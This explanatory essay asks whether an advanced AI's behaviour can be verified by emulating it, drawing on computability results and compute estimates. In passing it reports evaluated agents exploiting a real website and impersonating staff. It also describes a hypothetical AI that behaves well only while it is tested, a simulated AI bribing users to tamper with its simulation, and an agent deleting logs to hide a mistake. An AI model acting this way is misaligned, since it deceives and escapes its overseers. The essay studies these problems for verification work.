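# Whether an advanced AI's behaviour can be verified by emulating it, and what computation allows

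## What it means to verify an AI by emulating it

An AI model is a computer program, and one way to find out what a program will do is to run a copy of it somewhere harmless and watch. A developer, customer or regulator runs the system on trial inputs, judges its behaviour, and uses that evidence to decide whether to give it access to real files or money. This is fairly simple for a single trial, but it gets harder when the verifier (the person, program or institution doing the checking) wants to know about untested situations or the system's goals.

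### The program and its surroundings

Most of the systems at issue today are large language models. Each consists of a fixed series of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values come from training. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program uses the input and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The output is the text added this way.

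A model that only writes text becomes an agent when somebody wraps it in software that carries out part of its output as commands. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to tidy its files. The model prints a command to list a shared folder, and the wrapper runs it and adds the listing to the model's input. The model then prints another command, perhaps one that deletes a duplicate, and the process repeats until the model prints that the job is finished. Everything from the request to that point is one run. The commands are the agent's tools, and its environment is whatever responds to them, including the file server, other programs, any website the agent opens, and an employee who answers its question about an old folder.

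Evaluators can easily misjudge where an AI's environment ends. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an incident report on its publications page, *Our latest work*, about three events in October 2026. Agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation tried exploits on Epoch's real website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

### Copies, approximations and proofs

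Emulating the agent means reproducing its computation step by step, so that the copy gives the same outputs as the original on the same inputs. Nobody can do this for a brain. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) discusses what running a scanned human brain on a computer would take, and rules out a perfect copy at the start because the brain is almost certainly chaotic. But a model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly.

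Random sampling and rounding both make exact emulation harder. The program usually picks its next token partly by chance. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning models at a "temperature" of 0.6, which allows some randomness, and ordinary models at zero, where the program always takes the most likely token. To emulate a reasoning model run this way, the emulator needs the same random draws as part of its input. Computers also round as they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and on a shared chip the order can depend on how many other requests are in progress. A difference in the last digit may change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text can then differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on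 a family of models whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek has published, describes low-level routines that remove this dependence, so that results agree bit for bit. Exact emulation of a large model is therefore possible, but the software has to be designed for it.

A simulation is any model, exact or approximate, from which someone learns what the system would do. An emulation is an exact simulation. Turing (1950) describes an approximate one in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that a digital computer could not predict the exact answers of a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities, but could give the right sort of answer. Asked for π, the computer might choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most probable, and a questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

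How close an approximation must come depends on what it is for. Yudkowsky calls a simulation "adequate" if using it in place of the real process yields very nearly the same value. In a comment on the same page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a standard based only on behaviour, that a judge as competent as the modeller should find it hard to tell the model from the original by inputs and outputs. The file-tidying agent shows why the choice of standard matters. A small imitation that needs little computation could agree with the original on every routine renaming but differ on the one occasion in ten thousand when the original would wipe a backup. Its average accuracy would be very high, but it would be useless for verifying the agent's behaviour.

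A behavioural test means running the system on chosen inputs and judging what it does. The judging is a separate step, because someone has to decide whether deleting a given folder was tidying or damage. A prediction is a claim about what a run will contain, made before the run. It can come from simulation or from experience with earlier runs. A proof shows from a program's text, without running it, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated class. For example, if the agent's wrapper refuses any delete command outside one scratch folder, a programmer can prove from the wrapper's code that the agent will never use it to delete payroll files stored elsewhere, whatever the model outputs. That proof covers every input but establishes almost nothing else about the agent.

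### One run, a class of inputs, an intention

The company may only want to know what the agent will do tonight with this request and this folder. Emulating the agent will show exactly that, if the copied environment responds as the real one would.

Or it may want to know what the agent does with any folder and any wording of the request, including folders in which an outsider has planted a file of malicious instructions. Each run samples one point of that class. Untested points stay open unless the class is small enough to exhaust, or unless there is some further reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. (No algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every possible program, and ruling out a rare failure by trial takes a great many trials; later sections take up both.)

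Intention is harder still to verify. Intention here means what a system is disposed to bring about across situations, including those it has not yet met, and implies nothing about an inner life. An agent that deletes a log file during a test may have classed the file as clutter, or may have deleted it to remove the record of an earlier mistake. The run is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to see what the agent does when the log is labelled as needed, or when it has good evidence that nobody will look. A claim about intention is therefore a claim about a class of situations, and some of the most informative are among the hardest to stage. Good conduct is ambiguous in the same way. *The Reverse Basilisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that has learned it is inside a simulation built to test it, and that behaves well until its makers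 let it out.

A good deal of confusion comes from treating a claim about one run of an AI as a claim about the system as a whole. For example, "We can emulate it, so we know what it will do" is true of a single run, but people take it to describe the system.

### What a run costs

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to counting such operations, accordingly assigns 2 × N × M FLOP to a layer that connects N artificial neurons to M others. Summed over the network, this gives

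cost of a run ≈ 2 × (active parameters) × (tokens processed).

The word "active" is there because many recent models are mixtures of experts. They divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Prucs and colleagues give the example of Mixtral-8×7B, which uses two of its eight experts for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4*, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion for each token. Twice 49 billion is 9.8 × 10^10, so processing a token takes about 10^11 FLOP.

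The token count includes every token the model processes, in both the prompt and the reply. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) counts tokens this way for a pipeline that alternates between model calls and code execution, and puts everything outside the model at a negligible share of the computation. Deleting a file, for example, takes very little computation compared with processing the thousands of tokens that lead up to the deletion.

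Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts an ordinary query at 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For the tidying job, we assume 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens of commands, listings and reasoning. The total computation then depends heavily on whether the operator keeps the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If so, the model spends 10^11 FLOP on each token only once. If not, it has to reprocess the previous 99 steps at the start of step 100. Training takes more computation per token, at 6 FLOP per parameter, because the backward pass that adjusts the weights takes twice as much as the forward pass, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives.

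| DeepSeek-V4-Pro at work | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary query | 9,000 | 9 × 10^14 |
| The tidying job, earlier results kept | 200,000 | 2 × 10^16 |
| The tidying job, everything recomputed at each step | 10.1 million | 10^18 |
| Pre-training, at 6 FLOP per active parameter | 33 trillion | 10^25 |

Storing the results is especially useful to a verifier. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a scheme that keeps them on disk so that requests with the same opening can share them. A tester who wants to see a thousand variations on the last step of the tidying job then needs to compute the first 99 steps only once.

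The rule of 2 FLOP leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to all the earlier ones. *AgentTTS* (2025) gives the FLOP per token as 2M + 4LDt, where M is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, D the width of the network and t the number of preceding tokens. For a conventional model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the first term is 1.4 × 10^11. The second grows by about 2.6 million for each preceding token and overtakes the first at around 53,000 tokens, so by the end of a 200,000-token job attention would account for most of the computation. Developers work hard to slow this growth. At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token of the company's previous model. Even so, 10^11 FLOP per token is a lower bound for long runs.

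A budget in FLOP alone may be unreliable. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the price of serving a language model and has to include memory speed, network speed between chips and latency, as well as arithmetic. No one knows the length of a run in advance, either. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they evaluated used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Their tasks were mathematics and science problems, which are very different from an agent misbehaving in a file system, but a verifier who bases a budget on successful runs could well set it too low.

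### Cheap for whom

Checking a system by emulation takes resources comparable to the system's own, but this is hardly a burden for a developer who has the weights and wants to check one run. Emulating the model just means running it, as the developer does for every customer. By the figures above, the FLOP used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be enough for nearly 500 million tidying jobs. A million test runs would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training. A billion would take twice as much as pre-training did, which is a heavy burden even for the developer.

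An outsider starts from a worse position. If a company keeps its weights secret, an outsider cannot copy the model and can only send inputs and read outputs on the company's terms. If the weights are public, the outsider has to store all of them, even though each token uses only a small fraction. DeepSeek lists the parameters of V4-Pro's experts as four-bit numbers and most of the rest as eight-bit numbers. Even if all 1.6 trillion parameters were four-bit, they would fill 800 gigabytes of fast memory when the model runs at normal speed.

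If a future system is larger than any machine the verifier owns, the main problem is time. A slower machine can still emulate a faster one if it has enough storage, but a verifier with a thousandth of the speed needs about six weeks to reproduce an hour's run. If the original is already in use, it can run for another thousand hours in that time.

### Turing's surprise and Hibbard's simulator

Having a program without knowing what it will do is a problem older than AI. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do, and later critics turned this into the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He said the critics wrongly assumed that a mind presented with a fact immediately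 sees all its consequences.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and doubted that a thousand years would be enough. Someone with the program and a similar computer could have run it and had the answer in two seconds. An outsider who can only query a closed model likewise has only its replies to go on, while its developer can run the model itself.

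*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that designers simulate an AI before building it. Hibbard had earlier helped create Vis5D, a tool for exploring weather simulations in three dimensions, and wanted a similar tool for exploring the consequences of an AI design. A learning agent, which takes no actions beyond reporting its result, first observes a history h of the real world, in which people deal with other AI agents that are assumed safe. It then picks the single program q that best explains this history to serve as the simulated world. This is the program with the highest value of P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of q in bits and the second factor penalises longer programs.

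The proposed AI goes into this world with a utility function u, which scores histories between 0 and 1, and a discount γ, which shrinks the weight of later scores. It values a history h and a possible action a by

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

where ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the world model returns observation o. The AI takes the action with the highest value, the world model draws an observation from ρ, and the exchange repeats up to a fixed end date. Designers generate many such futures, browse them on a display like Google Earth, and compute statistics on, for example, human health and wealth.

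These futures show what the AI expects to happen if it gets its way, and Hibbard did not present them as forecasts. The AI plans with ρ and the simulated world also runs on ρ, so the simulation would not reveal errors in the AI's model of the world. The method could therefore expose a bad goal but would miss a disaster caused by such an error. It also requires the goal to be written down as u. Nobody can read such a function off the weights of a language model, so the part of the method that concerns intention does not apply to the file-tidying agent. Hibbard had a proof that the search for q finishes in finite time, but that is far from showing that the search is practical, and he ended by calling for computationally feasible versions.

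Hibbard recognised that the simulated AI might work out from the world model that it was in a simulation, and offer its human users a real-world bribe to tamper with the simulation in its favour. To prevent this, he defined the utility function u over the simulated world only, set it to zero after the end date, and forbade anyone to look at the simulation until it was over. He did not claim that this settled the matter. He thought the greatest risk was that users might be tempted to modify the system so that it acted in the real world on their behalf.

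### The dispute on LessWrong

Commenters on *Dreams of AIXI*, a LessWrong post from 2010 or earlier, discussed at length whether anyone competent would need to run the program at all. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every program that could explain its observations. The post concluded from AIXI that simulation is the core of intelligence and that more intelligent beings will simulate more.

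One commenter objected that a sufficiently capable designer would almost never simulate another program. The owner of a chess program wants it to make legal moves and win, and a bank wants its software to block unauthorised transactions and keep an audit trail. Each cares about a short list of properties, and a designer can choose a program for which those properties are easy to prove. The post's author answered that no general method can predict the output of an arbitrary program on a given input with less computation than running it, and that this is why engineers simulate aircraft and chips.

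The objector accepted the point about arbitrary programs but denied that it mattered. To show that one can know what a program does without running it, he posted a one-line routine that adds up a list of numbers and offered ten dollars to anyone who could make it fail. Another reader immediately won with a list that loops back on itself and never ends. Both sides could cite the result, since the objector, who favoured proof, had made an error in a single line, and the reader had found it by reasoning, without running anything.

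For much of the thread the two were answering different questions, as the original poster acknowledged. He meant the output for one given input, and his opponent meant properties over a whole range of inputs, which the poster thought took more computation to establish. That is not necessarily so, since proving once that a correct routine will add up any finite list takes less time than adding up a billion particular lists. For an arbitrary tangled program, though, the proof may be infeasible even when a single run takes little computation.

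The argument came up again years later in the comments on *The Reverse Basilisk*. One participant argued that a superintelligence would know whether a program served its interests before ever running it. Another replied that showing an AI to be aligned might be far harder than building a convincing simulation for it, and that nobody had given a reason to think otherwise. A third said that almost no programs can be understood without running them. Someone replied that "almost none" depends on how one weights an infinite set of programs, and that programmers don't pick theirs at random anyway.

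The most useful remark in that later thread is that writing a program together with a proof that it has some property is very different from receiving a finished program and looking for a proof afterwards. The case for doing without simulation assumes the first approach, in which designers keep to programs they can understand. The wrapper around the file-tidying agent could be written this way, but the model inside it was not, because training selected its 1.6 trillion numbers for performance, without regard to whether anyone could later prove things about them.

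## Whether any general procedure can tell harmful programs from harmless ones

No tool for screening finished programs, such as trained models, can correctly report for every program and every input whether the run would do harm. The proof adapts Turing's 1936 result about a simpler question, whether a program ever stops. Several writers have concluded from this theorem that nobody could contain or certify a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. The theorem is sound, but their conclusion also depends on assumptions about the AI and what a verifier has to deliver.

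### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero eventually stops, while one that counts up without limit runs forever. The halting problem is to decide, from a program's text and input, whether it will stop, or "halt". A solution would be an algorithm that always finishes with the right answer, for every program and every input.

Suppose somebody has written one, called Halt(P, x), which returns "yes" if program P halts on input x and "no" if it does not. A programmer can then build a new program around it:

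Contrary(P): if Halt(P, P) returns "yes", loop for ever; if it returns "no", stop.

Contrary can be run on its own text. If Halt(Contrary, Contrary) returns "yes", Contrary loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns "no", Contrary stops, so the answer is wrong again. The argument doesn't depend on how Halt works, so it rules out every candidate. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the situation to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up her own entry and does the opposite.

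Only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable. For any single program and input, one of two trivial algorithms, "always print yes" and "always print no", gives the correct answer, though it may be very hard to find out which. Some programs are also easy to predict. Anyone can tell that the countdown will halt, and a short program could predict it too. People often mistakenly take the theorem to mean that programs are unpredictable. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), for instance, describes computers as "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them".

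A verifier can confirm that a program halts by running it for long enough. No amount of running can show that a program never halts, so confirming that requires an argument from the code.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from halting to semantic properties in general, which depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs and not on how the code is written. He proved that every semantic property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it ever prints the letter X, but a checker can decide whether a program's text is under a hundred lines long by counting the lines, because length is not a semantic property.

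Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a short version of the proof. Pick a property, and suppose that a program which never produces any output lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.) Let q be some program that has the property. For any program M and input w, write a new program M′ that does the following with an input y:

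1. run M on w and throw away the result;
2. then run q on y and return its output.

If M halts on w, M′ gives the same outputs as q and so has the property. If M does not halt on w, M′ never gets past the first step and does not have the property. An algorithm that could decide the property for every program could decide it for M′, and so solve the halting problem.

### Harm and HaltHarm

The best-known application to AI is an argument by a group of computer scientists, first in a preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and then in a journal version by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world through its output. Containing it takes two functions:

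- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE, and allows it otherwise.

They then construct a program to defeat Harm. It takes a Turing machine T (a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) and an input I:

HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I; then execute HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() is any procedure that harms people and finishes in a finite time. While T is running, it only changes symbols on its own tape, which harms no one. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if and only if T halts on I. If Harm were always correct, it could be used to determine whether any T halts on any I, which would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist, and neither can a Control that blocks all the harmful runs and no others.

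The argument assumes that "harm" has an exact definition, which makes the verifier's task easier. It also assumes that some program does harm, which nobody disputes, and that running T is harmless in itself, which is close enough to true. Its only strong assumption is that T may use unlimited time and memory.

### Whether a checker must simulate

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that a solution "must simulate the execution" of R on D in isolation, because the check itself must not hurt anyone. In their abstract, they call the necessary simulation theoretically and practically impossible.

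A checker does not always need to simulate a program to classify it correctly, and simulation sometimes gives no answer. Suppose a program counts upwards forever and its code contains no instruction that affects anything outside it. A checker that searches the code for such instructions will find none and can return FALSE at once. A checker that simulates the program will never return anything.

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine on any input, as the glossary in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper explains. But if nothing harmful has happened yet, there is no general way to tell whether to keep the simulation running.

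The theorem holds without the claim, because its proof depends only on what Harm returns. It applies equally whether Harm simulates R, reads R's code, searches for proofs, or combines these methods. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that emulation is the only way to check an AI. It also rules out replacing emulation with a cleverer algorithm that works for every program.

### From every program to one superintelligence

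Alfonseca and colleagues use three assumptions to connect the theorem, which is about all programs, to the paper's title, which is about superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that the state of the world includes every input such a machine could take, and that HarmHumans() is among the superintelligence's possible operations. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

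The ability to run any program does not by itself make a system's harmfulness undecidable. Suppose the file-tidying agent from the previous section gets a tool that runs arbitrary scripts, with unlimited memory but no access to the company's files. Its wrapper still refuses every delete command outside one scratch folder. The agent can now compute anything a computer can, but the proof that it will never delete the payroll files still holds.

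Suppose the agent does whatever it is told, has permission to wipe backups, and receives the request "Run this script, and when it finishes, wipe the backup." The agent wipes the backup only if the script halts, and no algorithm can tell for every possible script whether it will halt. Whether the agent will do harm is therefore undecidable, because the harmful action depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. Whether a given superintelligence is like this depends on how its makers built it.

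Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make a similar leap in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026). They argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, and infer that powerful enough models will be unpredictable. But some questions about a system can be undecidable, such as whether its script tool will ever finish, even when the verifier's question has a simple answer.

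Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. Among all Turing machines with n internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No algorithm can identify it for every n. In 2021 even the five-state case was open. The record holder halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines seemed never to halt, though nobody had proved it. The researchers reasoned that inspecting a superintelligence must be harder than inspecting these tiny machines.

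But a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse, because people look for busy beavers among small machines with extreme behaviour, while a large program may have been written to be understood. According to the paper, undecidability means that methods must grow more complex without limit as n grows, but it does not rule out an answer for any particular n. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

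### Choosing a program that can be checked

Alfonseca and colleagues also consider the objection, raised in the LessWrong dispute, that a designer can choose a program that is easy to check. They say that formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that engineers use it for tasks such as train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They consider these features unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

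The point about languages is weak, since programmers routinely use Turing-complete languages to write programs whose properties are easy to prove. The rest is a prediction about engineering, that no program capable of such tasks will come with a useful proof of safety. Computability theory does not establish this prediction, but it could well be right, because proving even modest properties of a large trained network can take a great deal of computation.

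In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that AI safety, like cryptography, should focus on the worst case because it shows what resources a full solution needs. He expects that technology will eventually force people to face that case, as a superintelligence that improves itself. He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code. Cryptographers plan for the worst because an attacker chooses the case. An AI developer is in a better position because it chooses its own design, at least until the AI under examination can write programs itself and has some reason to get them past verification.

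Melo and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. They define acceptable behaviour with a judge function J(i, o), which returns True if output o is acceptable for input i. No verifier can decide, for every possible AI, whether all its outputs would satisfy J. But a designer can start with a finite set of components proven to satisfy J and combine them only by operations that preserve this property. This method can produce infinitely many systems that satisfy J. They propose that developers build only systems made this way and guarantee that each one halts.

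An ordinary feed-forward neural network already halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input is L bits long, a verifier could in principle try all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues also suggest a more practical approach, running J on each output and, if it returns False, substituting a dummy output that J accepts. The combined system then satisfies J by construction. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is now writing J, which for the file-tidying agent would have to distinguish tidying from damage.

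A program with loops may never halt. A language model keeps producing tokens until it generates an end marker, so operators impose a maximum length. An agent runs the model inside a second loop. Some methods for improving reasoning add another by inserting the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop thinking. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

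They also propose a utility function, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. Unlike the counter, which stops the system regardless of what the model does, the utility function stops only a system that actually maximises U, and whether a system has the goal its designers intended is part of what the verifier is trying to find out.

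### Why guaranteed halting is not enough

If a system is guaranteed to halt, a verifier can decide whether it is harmless on a single input by running it and looking at the result. Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable, but this can fail when the system must be harmless on all inputs. For example, a program G could, on input n, run a Turing machine T for n steps, do harm if T has halted by then, and otherwise stop. G halts on every input, but it does harm on some input if and only if T eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such G whether it is always harmless.

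Their neural network avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length. A fixed limit on the number of steps in the whole run also works, because a program that stops within K steps can read at most K symbols of its input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

Real computers also have finite memory, so any question about whether they halt is decidable in principle, but there can be far too many cases to check. Melo and colleagues note that one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and that checking a computer exhaustively takes a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. They suggest aiming for limits around 2^80, with perhaps 32 final states that human specialists could examine one by one. At one FLOP per step, 2^80 steps would take roughly a tenth of the computation used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

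A time limit solves the problem of decidability for one run of the tidying job, because the verifier can emulate the job up to the limit. Whether the verifier could predict the outcome with less computation is a separate question. Checking every possible request is infeasible, because a request of just 100 characters, at eight bits each, can take 2^800 forms, or about 10^241. The verifier would need a proof that covers many requests at once.

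The limit on running time has to cover the system's whole working life. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves an equivalent of Rice's theorem for robots that respond to each input within a fixed number of instructions but operate forever. In one version of the proof, a robot sits idle while simulating a Turing machine a few instructions at a time, and switches to forbidden behaviour if the machine ever halts.

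The proof requires that the robot can perform unlimited computation itself or get the results from an outside computer. It also requires that a period of idling cannot make a violation acceptable and that, where idling is itself a violation, earlier activity cannot excuse it. An AI service could meet these conditions if it runs permanently, its memory can keep growing and only each reply has a time limit, but a nightly job with a limit on the whole run could not.

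Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also prove that no verifier of any kind can always succeed by reading a robot's program and testing it for a finite time. In that proof the robot can learn the verdict and then act against it, so the result does not apply to a verifier whose verdict stays secret.

### Verifiers that may decline to answer

The undecidability theorems apply to procedures that must answer correctly for every program. A company could instead use a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", and deploy only the programs it approves. Such a verifier can always finish and never make a mistake. The crudest version returns "unknown" every time, and better versions approve more programs. The theorems imply only that every such verifier will fail to approve some harmless programs.

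In the journal version of their argument, though not in the preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss approximate solutions. They say that, at best, people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This applies to a verifier that must classify every program as harmful or harmless. One that can abstain may make no errors, but it will turn away some harmless programs. An error rate is also an average over many programs, so it gives little assurance about a program designed to evade the verifier.

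In 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a limit that holds even when abstaining is allowed. Their result depends on three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

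They prove that no system can have all three. Let A be an AI that examines programs and certifies those that halt on every input. A trace is a complete record of the steps A takes in reaching a verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan define a program G that takes another program P and a trace T:

1. Check whether T is a valid trace in which A certifies P. If not, stop.
2. If it is, run P on the pair (P, T) and return a different output from the one P gives.

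If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified that P halts. But A can never certify that G halts. If it did, it would produce a trace T* of that certification, and G, run on the pair (G, T*), would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that G halts, which A cannot do, so A falls short of human-level reasoning as defined.

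The same holds for whether a program enters certain predefined harmful states, provided that A always finishes and never enters such states itself. Even if A only has to give probabilities that are correct to within 0.25, and always finishes, there is still a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains.

This rules out a verifier that is accurate, has its users' trust, and can certify every program that those users can prove harmless. It leaves open how many useful programs a verifier can certify, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that the number could be vast. Under the strict definition of human-level reasoning, a single failure disqualifies a system. The users' proof also assumes that A is accurate, and it fails if that assumption is wrong.

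Retraining A to recognise G produces a new system with its own problem program. This limitation seems minor for a company checking agents, because the company can refuse to deploy a program built around traces of its own verifier. More speculatively, Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call on their own verifier may be plausible once AI systems have general-purpose abilities.

### Finite hardware and self-modification

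In a preprint responding to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no procedure for certifying the safety of a general AI can be infallible (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) all at once. This follows from Rice's theorem when inputs are unlimited. For finite machines, the argument relies on two other results.

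Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A verifier would face this problem when checking whether a safety requirement, written as such a sentence, holds in every possible finite configuration of hardware and surroundings. For any Turing machine, a logician can write a sentence describing a complete table of its tape at each moment, ending in a halt. A finite table of this kind exists only if the machine halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite configurations exactly when the machine never halts. Deciding whether sentences are true in all finite configurations would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

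A verifier that searches the configurations in order of size will eventually find a violation if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends. Computer scientists call a problem co-RE if such a search can confirm every "no" answer. This problem is co-RE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any co-RE problem.

The result does not apply to a single machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite structure, but argues that a system able to modify itself might change into any other configuration. However, an AI confined to a particular data centre cannot change into a configuration too large to fit there.

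For the fixed case, the preprint argues that the check can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Most experts believe that no algorithm can solve PSPACE-hard problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

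Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that, if this belief is correct, some safety specifications have no sub-exponential procedure. That does not follow, because some running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The result also concerns the hardest specifications that a very expressive logical language allows, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that others may be tractable. A rule against deleting anything outside a scratch folder is very simple by comparison.

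The preprint then considers AI that changes itself through an update rule, which maps each program to its successor. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. It assumes that the update depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. This assumption fits neural networks badly, since two networks with identical outputs but different weights can diverge after the same training step. The proof also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita recognises that a developer could avoid this result by restricting the update rule, though this would limit the system's ability to improve itself.

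The preprint concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can predict whether the next update will keep a program safe, even if the program is already known to be safe. Its own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so a one-line algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is correct for any program known to be safe.

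With a different update rule, the prediction can be undecidable. Suppose the new system must finish running a program specified by the old one before it answers anything. It is then safe only if that program halts. Whether a certificate can still hold after an update therefore depends on the update rule, and a developer who controls the rule can choose one that makes the question decidable.

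## Whether one run can be predicted for less than it costs

A verifier who wants to know how one run will end can emulate it up to its time limit. This takes at least 2 × 10^16 FLOP for the file-tidying agent, and a company with a million such runs to check would like to use less compute. No method can predict every program with less compute than running the program takes. A particular system may still have a shortcut, and researchers have found shortcuts for language models that work on some questions.

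### The time hierarchy theorem

Choose a time limit of T steps, and ask whether program P, given input x, prints "yes" within that limit. Running P for T steps gives the answer. Suppose somebody has written a faster method, Predict(P, x), which always answers correctly and finishes with time to spare. A programmer can then turn it against itself, as Contrary did with Halt in the halting proof:

Opposite(P): run Predict(P, P); if it returns "yes", print "no"; if it returns "no", print "yes".

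Run on its own text, Opposite gets the prediction before the limit and prints the other answer, so Predict cannot exist.

The contradiction does not arise if Predict needs more than T steps. Opposite has then printed nothing by the time limit, so the correct answer is "no", and Predict can return it after the limit.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. In it, the limit on steps is a function f(n) that grows with the input's length n. For any reasonable f, some Turing machine can answer a certain yes-or-no question in about f(n) log f(n) steps, but none can answer it in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(n). *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives the example of functions that take n² log² n steps to compute and cannot be computed in n².

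The logarithm in the theorem comes from the overhead of emulation. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns showed that a single machine with two tapes can reproduce T steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about T log T steps. For a trillion steps, log T is about 40. So the best general predictor needs at least about as many steps as the original, and emulation needs at most a modest multiple of that. A verifier with the same chips and software as the developer avoids this overhead.

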